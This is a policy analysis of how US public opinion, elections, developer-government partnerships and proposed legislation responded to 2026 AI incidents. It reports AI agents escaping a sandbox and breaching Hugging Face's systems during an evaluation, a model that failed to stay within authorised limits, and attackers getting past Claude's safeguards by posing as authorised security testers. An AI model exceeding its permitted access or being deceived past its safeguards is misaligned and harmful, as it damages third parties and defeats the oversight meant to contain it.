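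In August YouGov asked Britons a question specifically about accidents, namely which rules should be in place to prevent "rogue AI outbreaks". Sixty-four percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their systems cause, 61 percent wanted stricter government regulation of testing and 42 percent wanted independent audits before release. Only 24 percent chose industry self-regulation and voluntary codes. These answers are the clearest sign of distrust in the companies, but the question's alarming premise may have encouraged them, and there are no earlier answers to compare them with.

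Americans did not trust AI much before the breach either. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. They also have little confidence in politicians to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of it, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

### What moved voters in November

The midterm elections on 3 November came less than four months after the breach. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring give the same 56 percent total but describe the question as covering "AI and data centers". If so, the total could include voters angry about electricity bills as well as voters frightened by OpenAI's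 agents.

Data centres explain much more of the AI vote than the agent incidents do. They were a local issue with obvious costs, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Opposition to them also predated the incidents. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. The figure in the NBC exit poll was 76 percent, a small difference given that Gallup surveyed adults and NBC surveyed voters.

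| Source of anger | Before the July breach | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 7 in 10 opposed one in their community (Gallup, May) | 76% of voters did (NBC, November) |
| Jobs | 71% expected fewer jobs within 20 years (Pew, June) | 65% saw a high risk to many jobs (Ipsos, October) |
| AI agents acting alone | Little polling | Most worried about models harming people (CBS, September) |
| Nvidia scandal | Not yet public | Story broke five days before the vote |

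Fears about agents may have contributed indirectly to opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Some people may have opposed data centres because they were the part of AI they could vote against. But the CBS exit poll found that most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted for Republican candidates, so the issue rarely seems to have outweighed party.

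Newsweek's analysis found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then were AI "boosters" on its scorecard, but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too. More usefully, it also found that the parties' average positions on AI safety were close, and that data centres were the only AI issue on which party predicted a member's stance. Voters worried about escaped agents therefore had no obvious party to choose, unlike voters angry about data centres.

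Voters also had bigger concerns than AI. In CNN's exit poll, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39 percent of voters named the economy as their top issue and 32 percent named democracy. The other 29 percent named immigration, health care, foreign policy or crime, so AI was not among the top issues named. Wiblin's guess that AI was the fourth or fifth most important driver of the result is plausible.

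The Nvidia scandal probably had almost no effect on the vote. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to the chipmaker's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later, after the election. The scandal could affect later polls about AI companies, but it concerns chip sales to China, not how models behave.

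Wiblin thinks the agent incidents had more effect on Congress than on voters. He says the Hugging Face breach and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did the most to build support in Congress for action. Wiblin wants a slowdown and gives no vote counts from before and after these events, but the Senate's bipartisan response that September fits his view.

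### Do attacks rally people while accidents turn them against the maker?

Attacks can unite people behind their government, but they do not always do so. Gallup measured President George W. Bush's approval at 51 percent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 90 percent two weeks later. In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and Spain's governing party, which had blamed the wrong group, lost an election three days later.

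Private contractors may not share in a rally in public support after an attack. In 2001, private companies hired by the airlines screened passengers at American airports. Federal rules allowed short knives on board, so the hijackers could have carried theirs through without any mistake by the screeners. Congress still replaced the companies with federal employees at almost every airport. An AI developer whose safeguards an attacker had beaten might be in a similar position, even if the public directed most of its anger at the attacker.

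The June 2026 order against Anthropic is not a proper test of the rally claim, because it did not follow an attack. It also did not win the president much approval. By late September, 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), though by then he was also resisting calls to slow development.

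The July breach is a fairer test of the claim about accidents, and the public reacted less strongly than the theory of betrayal would suggest. People wanted liability and stricter rules, but similar demands were common before July. In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but only 54 percent thought so in the AP-NORC poll in September. Democrats barely changed, at 77 and 76 percent. Different pollsters asked the two questions, but a drop among Republicans alone is what we would expect if they were following a president who had rejected a slowdown.

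The breach may also have been too remote to provoke the reaction the experiments predict. It killed nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of the company it mainly harmed. The poll questions were mostly about AI in general, so the results cannot show whether people turned against OpenAI in particular or against all developers.

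## Whether misuse attacks turn developers into national-security partners

An angry public might want to punish a developer whose model helped an attacker, while officials trying to prevent the next attack might want to hire it. The argument that they will hire it has four steps:

1. An attack gives the government an enemy to fight.
2. Fighting that enemy takes highly capable AI models.
3. Only a few companies have such models.
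4. The government therefore gives those companies contracts, access to secrets and protection.

If this is right, a misuse attack would raise developers' standing and perhaps give them more say over who can use the most powerful models. Developers and the government already work together in several ways that resemble the predicted partnership.

### The partnerships so far

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5 that it considered too dangerous for general release. The 11 launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. Members use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

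OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, a month later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. The programme now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse security work. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for hacking, which approved organisations use to test defences through authorised attacks. OpenAI reviews every application, and paying for a contract does not guarantee access.

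The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for abilities that affect national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

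Much less is public about classified work. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview by the end of April 2026, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

| Arrangement | Start | Participants | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
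| Project Glasswing | 7 April 2026 | About 200 organisations by June | Defensive work; up to $100 million of free use, then payment |
| Daybreak | May 2026 | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, some in defence and law enforcement | Only for systems the customer owns or has permission to test; no resale |
| CAISI testing | August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from 5 May 2026 | Voluntary; tests before and after release, some in classified settings |
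| Pentagon contracts | Summer 2025 | Anthropic (until their 2026 dispute), Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each; most other terms not public |

### Partnership without an attack

The timing of these arrangements does not fit the argument well. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the first testing agreements to August 2024, more than a year before Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The Pentagon contracts also came before that report. Less than four months after it, the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic's products. Anthropic started Glasswing because of what its own model could do and because of the attacks it expected once others had similar models.

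The clearest example of an attack leading to cooperation is small. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). On 3 September it also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants organisations to use within six months. Priority groups include utilities, local governments and small banks.

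In both Glasswing and Daybreak the developer pays at first, whereas under the argument the government would pay. The companies also stand to gain. A utility that builds its defences around a model may well go on to pay for it, and a company with 2,000 approved organisations has many allies if Washington considers restricting its models.

Accidents have also brought officials and developers closer. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were developing secret safety measures less than a month after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The companies were also suggesting ways to keep their federal contracts.

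Late in 2026, officials on the president's AI task force urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting. A month earlier, the task force had threatened companies with unspecified consequences if they failed to report, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg. The argument predicts this kind of protection, but officials proposed it after a series of breaches by the companies' own models.

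Rivalry with China can protect American developers from strict rules after an accident as easily as after an attack. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the administration responded to the agent hacks by arguing that such rules would help China.

### Whether defenders need the best models

Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Even if that count is right, the flaws still have to be checked, reported and fixed, which Anthropic says is now the slow part. A model can write a patch, but at a water utility, for example, someone still has to install it and take responsibility if the pumps stop.

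Some defenders can also manage with a weaker model, as Hugging Face did in July with the Chinese GLM-5.2. A government that wanted to fight attackers might therefore need good models but not any particular American company.

One company may also not stay ahead for long. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months. Until then, Anthropic and the government could both bargain from strong positions.

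### Who depended on whom

In April 2026, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products as a supply-chain risk while the White House sought wider access to the company's Mythos. Anthropic's Dario Amodei met officials on 17 April to discuss that access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By 29 April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation, Solender and Curi reported.

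The government also wanted a say in who else could use the model. Anthropic planned to extend access from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and officials reportedly doubted that the company had enough computing power. Anthropic told reporters that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

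On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, roughly twice as many as it had first proposed, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. Officials had apparently delayed Anthropic's choice of customers for a month without issuing an order, and the company had accepted that they would help decide who joined. In August it was still expanding the programme "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

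That cooperation did not protect Anthropic from the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came ten days after the expansion. The Commerce Department, which had been testing Anthropic's models as a partner through CAISI, issued the order that shut the two models down. A week before the order, the president had signed a memorandum on government use of the most capable AI models. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, approved of the memorandum but wanted defenders to be able to use those models.

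#### The developer as the weak point

Partnership is harder to defend when attackers keep getting past a developer's safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), relaying a WIRED article, describes attacks between May and August 2026 by groups that mostly used Claude, along with open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One group broke into at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina.

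All four got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing. GTG-1002's operators had made a similar claim to Claude a year earlier. CrowdStrike, whose researchers found the attacks, is also a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic can't easily dismiss the findings as those of a hostile critic.

The known victims were mostly in Latin America, which probably limited the reaction in Washington. If the 15 organisations had been hospitals in Texas, senators would have asked why the same lie still worked. Anthropic could have offered the senators help and its logs, but the logs would also have shown what the company had failed to notice.

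### Partner or suspect

After an attack, how officials treated a developer would probably depend on whether they could replace it, how it had handled safeguards, and whether the attacker used an open-weight or **hosted** model. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls or rents, and customers access it over the internet.

| Situation | Probable effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| Only one company can help | Officials court it, but have more reason to control or compel it |
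| Several companies can help | Officials have less reason to compel it, but can replace it if it objects to their terms |
| It followed its safeguards and the attacker beat them | It helps officials understand the attack, though they may demand stronger safeguards |
| It ignored warnings | It faces subpoenas, and officials distrust its advice |
| The attacker used its hosted model | It can supply records and cut off access, but the records may incriminate it |
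| The attacker used another company's open-weight model | It can offer help without having to defend its own product |

Being the only company able to help can therefore bring government interference as well as influence. In spring 2026 the White House wanted Mythos badly enough to look for a way around a government ban, and the same need gave it a reason to interfere in Anthropic's choice of customers. A company with several equal competitors would have less influence, but officials would also have less reason to interfere with it.

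A company that ignored warnings might still keep its contracts if no competitor could do the work. Officials would then depend on a developer they no longer trusted, and they might ask to place staff inside the company or to control its releases. The partnership would continue, but the developer would have less control over its models.

### When anyone can download the model

Suppose that in May 2027 a gang downloads an open-weight model, retrains it so that it no longer refuses to help with attacks, and runs it on rented servers. The gang uses it to break into eleven small waterworks in Iowa and stop their pumps for four days.

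The model's developer has no account to close and no logs to search. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In the Iowa case, officials could not recall the copy that stopped the pumps, but they could still try to restrict the developer's next release, or the chips and rented servers that run copies of this model.

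OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a much better position, partly because the attacker had used someone else's model. They could offer the waterworks free help within days, and truthfully tell Congress that a company hosting a model has records of its use and can switch it off. If Congress then banned companies from publishing the weights of highly capable models, it would also remove some of their cheapest competition.

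Such a ban would mainly hurt American companies that publish weights, even if the gang's model was Chinese. Criminals could still download models that foreign developers publish. American hospitals and small security companies that had relied on domestic open-weight models would have to pay for hosted models or switch to foreign open-weight ones.

#### What ARTEX shows about open models

Real attacks are harder to sort into open-model and closed-model cases. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX, the attack platform the FBI warned about in November 2026, to target more than 200 organisations in less than a fortnight. The group mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

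DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access to hosted versions. It is unclear which the group used. If the group used a hosted version, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and stopped them, just as an American developer could.

Cost may matter to attackers as much as the lack of supervision. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). At Anthropic's price of $25 per million for Mythos Preview, that would cost $35,000 before any discount for repeated text. Cheap models would therefore attract hackers even if every developer had equally strict safeguards.

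ARTEX has also given American officials a more personal reason to worry about such tools. The New York Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that the CIA and at least two other agencies found a breach of an unclassified system, and that investigators suspected the hackers had used ARTEX. EconoTimes' *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026) reports that officials believed the hackers probably had links to China, though EconoTimes could not verify the report. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* lists the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among the affected agencies. Its head, Jay Clayton, also chairs the president's AI task force, so the leader of an affected agency would help shape any federal response.

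#### What officials and advocates have said

Clayton told CNBC that open-source models, once released into the "digital atmosphere", can serve good or "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable, and encouraged open-weight models partly because foreign companies and researchers might build on American ones, which would spread American influence.

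Advocates of open models distrust the companies that would benefit from restrictions, as Yann LeCun did when Anthropic reported on GTG-1002. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that keeping models closed would not stop a foreign state from stealing the weights.

Hugging Face's experience in July supports the case for openness, since the company's defenders needed a model that would not refuse their requests. But Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software is weak in one respect, because users of a program want its flaws fixed, whereas a gang that has removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install better ones. His point about theft is stronger, though stealing weights is harder than downloading them.

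Chinese developers may settle part of this argument before Congress does. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. China's Ministry of Commerce has also proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. If those changes last, attackers will have fewer powerful new models to download, though the older ones they have already copied will still work. Closed American developers will also face less competition from free models.

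## Whether a model-caused accident ends industry self-governance

A developer whose model helped an attacker can offer to help officials catch the attacker. A loss-of-control accident involves no attacker, and the harm comes from a system that the company built, tested and supervised under its own rules. Some people therefore expect such an accident to end **self-governance**, the arrangement in which developers write, apply and check their own safety rules. The company would have to blame either its rules or its staff, and neither explanation gives the public a reason to leave it in charge.

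A coalition of advocacy groups made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies cited the summer's incidents and wrote that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

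The argument is incomplete because a failed rule may discredit only that rule, not self-governance as a whole. After the breach, OpenAI replaced a bad rule for handling severe alerts with a better one and kept the power to write such rules. Self-governance ends only if somebody outside the company writes the rules, checks them or can stop a model.

At first few people in power wanted to go that far. In late July a commentator complained in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that the breach of Hugging Face was largely being treated as a "giant oopsie" that needed no new laws. Eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Ted Cruz postponed his committee's work on a package of AI bills because senators could not agree, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

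### The companies' own pauses

Some developers did restrain themselves. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported that month, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

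No agency is known to have ordered any of this. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so the pauses are evidence that a company can act on its own rules. They are weaker evidence that those rules work, because the September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI judged it safe to resume its largest run.

One company's restraint also has limited value if its competitors do not follow. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, described this in October as a collective action problem, in which companies that put safety first risk falling behind (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). That problem would make self-governance unstable even without an accident such as an agent leaving its sandbox.

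Many people inside the industry seem to agree. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. George Whitesides's office, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

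President Trump did not. Two days later he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His suspicion has some basis, since strict rules can protect large companies from small ones, but Amodei was also asking for his own company to slow down.

AI companies cannot easily slow down together without the government's help, because an agreement among competitors to release fewer or later products can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that want a common pace may therefore need a law that sets one or lets them agree on one.

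### The September accord

The White House chose a milder course. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. They should also prevent models from hacking or from reaching other systems in unintended ways.
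2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and oversees the repairs.

The clause about unintended access reflects the summer's accidents, and Mascellino connects it to disclosures by three of the signatories. But the accord relies on self-governance. The companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the government did not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The accord does not penalize companies that break their promises or require them to publish their audit results (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). Trump called the commitments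 "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

The timetable set on 3 December is quick but slightly out of order. Outside auditors are due by 31 December, a month before the minimum internal standards, so they may at first have no agreed minimum to check a company against. According to CNA, the companies will also announce by 31 December how they plan to introduce controls that monitor alignment, meaning whether their models do what people intend.

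#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They answer to the president and his chief of staff (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027.

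Kupor wants more than the accord provides. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he told CNBC in October that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He also opposed a broad slowdown, because other countries would continue.

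The accord gives Kupor nothing to enforce, but Ferguson's commission may be able to act against a company that breaks a voluntary promise. A company that publicly promised four layers of control and built only two might have deceived consumers. The commission would have to show that the promise misled consumers, which would be harder if few of them had heard of it.

### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed taking more of the oversight of frontier AI away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revision of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband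 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In the comparison below, preemption means that federal law displaces state law.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Homeland Security | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce |
| Power to block or halt | Orders to slow or shut down a system after a covered incident | Secretary can block releases and issue emergency halts | Advanced models need approval before release | Emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
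| Auditing | None reported | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Liability and penalties | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | None reported | Civil or criminal penalties |
| State preemption | None reported | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Only weaker state laws give way |
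| Sponsors | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Adam Schiff (D) | Lori Trahan (D) |
| Status, early December 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee | Discussion draft | Newly introduced in the Senate | Outline published; July version in committee |

The FRONTIER entries on emergency orders and penalties come from the July version, because Trahan had published only an outline of her revision by late November. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. Senator Mark Warner has used the name SAFE AI Act for a separate proposal.

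The bills leave developers with very different amounts of freedom. Under FRONTIER, the company would still write its own safety framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the bill, says licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. Commerce would intervene only in an emergency. The bill would make self-governance a legal duty and add outside checks.

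MONITOR would go further by requiring permission for each release. SAFE would have the government set the standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies. In September, according to ANI, Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but the companies could withdraw those offers. SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

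However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a policy blueprint, warns that a testing requirement would constrain labs only to the extent that CAISI has the qualified staff and tools to keep up with releases. But it also says that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch.

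#### Would the bills have caught the breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that breach.

The first is the definition of a covered system. A system is covered only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing, its operator offers it to others, and it earned at least $500 million the previous year. OpenAI had never offered anyone the research model that caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was on sale but might have been too new to meet the revenue test.

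The second is the definition of an incident, which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI described the breach as occurring during an internal evaluation, which could exclude it. Homeland Security could answer that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, so whatever the agents did there happened outside it. Excluding only harm that stays inside the test environment would remove this ambiguity and still let companies provoke their models safely without reporting every result.

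Even a clearer definition would have helped only a little. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, but OpenAI had that ability and did not know that its agents were the intruders. The bill would have given the company 15 days to report an incident, and OpenAI went public a day after making the connection.

MONITOR's main power would not have covered the breach either, because nobody was seeking to release the research model. Requiring a licence to release a model is a natural remedy for misuse, since customers can misuse only the models they can access, but it does much less to prevent an accident inside a laboratory. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as formalising the administration's existing approach, which officials developed before the July accident out of fear of attackers.

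According to Crowell & Moring, the July version of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a breach that exposed five customer datasets would probably not qualify unless officials treated it as a warning of something worse.

SAFE is the draft that best fits the accident and most plainly shows its influence. Its evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally, so they might have seen the weak sandbox, and its liability rule would have given Hugging Face a clear claim against OpenAI. It also appeared last, more than four months after the breach, so its sponsors had time to study what went wrong.

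### What was under way before July

The accident did not cause the whole change, because much of it had already begun. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. By his account, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national-security worries about AI, but fear that Mythos's hacking abilities would be misused changed what they said and did before the accident happened.

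Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, and FRONTIER grew out of it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by brokerage firms and polices them under the SEC's supervision. Bloomberg's report came four days before OpenAI admitted its role in the breach.

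The main state laws on frontier AI are older still:

- **California's Senate Bill 53** passed in 2025.
- **New York's RAISE Act** passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- **Illinois's law** adds safety audits. By June 2026 DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) was already counting three state laws on frontier developers that the federal draft might displace.

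Legislators wrote these laws without an accident like July's to guide them. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it probably did not trigger California's duty to report a loss of control. Under the broader definition in the June federal draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without any actual harm. Unlike California's law, though, the draft left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

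States have continued to legislate since the breach. In October, California enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Companies looking for an auditor under the accord may find the state's approval useful, even though the White House did not ask for it.

Preemption has changed the most since June. The June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. FRONTIER, as introduced in July, would still have barred states from imposing some new duties. None of December's three Commerce bills would override a stronger state law.

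The Democrats' election victory explains that reversal at least as well as the accident, in which agents broke into a software company. OpenAI's admission came between the June draft and the November revision, but so did the election, which gave Democrats both chambers and control of the agenda. Trahan then made the change without Obernolte.

### Did developers lose their autonomy or write the rules?

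On one reading, developers are losing their independence. A year earlier, the dispute in Washington was largely about whether states should be able to regulate AI. Now three bills would let the Commerce Department block models, the FTC has subpoenaed two leading companies, and a bipartisan House caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen. Even the president's accord puts an auditor between a company and its board.

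The other reading is that developers helped to write the new rules and kept most of their freedom. Its best evidence is a bill that Anthropic drafted and privately showed to members of Congress, which became public on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes these terms:

- Developers would test their models, publish findings and hire evaluators registered with Commerce. They could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
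- The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
- Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. No other agency could suspend it.
- The law would override some state rules, including California's.

The court requirement would matter particularly to Anthropic, because Commerce did not ask a judge before issuing the June order that led the company to switch off two models. A hearing would have made officials explain which danger they saw, and the company could have answered. But the requirement would also slow the government down when the danger was real and growing by the hour.

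Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused damage or deaths on that scale. The test concerns future risk, so officials could act before a disaster, but they would need to persuade a judge that one was close. That would have been hard after the July breach, so the bill would probably have left OpenAI to decide for itself when to resume testing, as it did.

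Anthropic's position on state laws also looks less generous than before. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Whether its own draft is strong enough to justify replacing state rules is open to dispute. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier laboratories had, but he considered it weaker than FRONTIER.

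A company can help draft a law without controlling it. Companies in most regulated industries propose rules, partly because they know how their products work, and legislators can reject the self-serving parts. By December, the bills with the most support among safety advocates differed from Anthropic's draft on preemption, and SAFE also differed on almost everything else. Anthropic's draft did help define the options, however. Independent evaluators, incident reports and a high bar for stopping a model appear in both its bill and FRONTIER.

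The two readings fit different parts of self-governance. Outsiders are gaining a role in checking developers, and even the companies now accept this. Developers still write most of the rules and would continue to under FRONTIER. The power to stop a model moved towards the government in June, before any of OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

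These measures are all still proposals. Eleven bills containing other parts of the Great American AI Act cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating a safety bill that sources described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). In November, Lieu still hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ended. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

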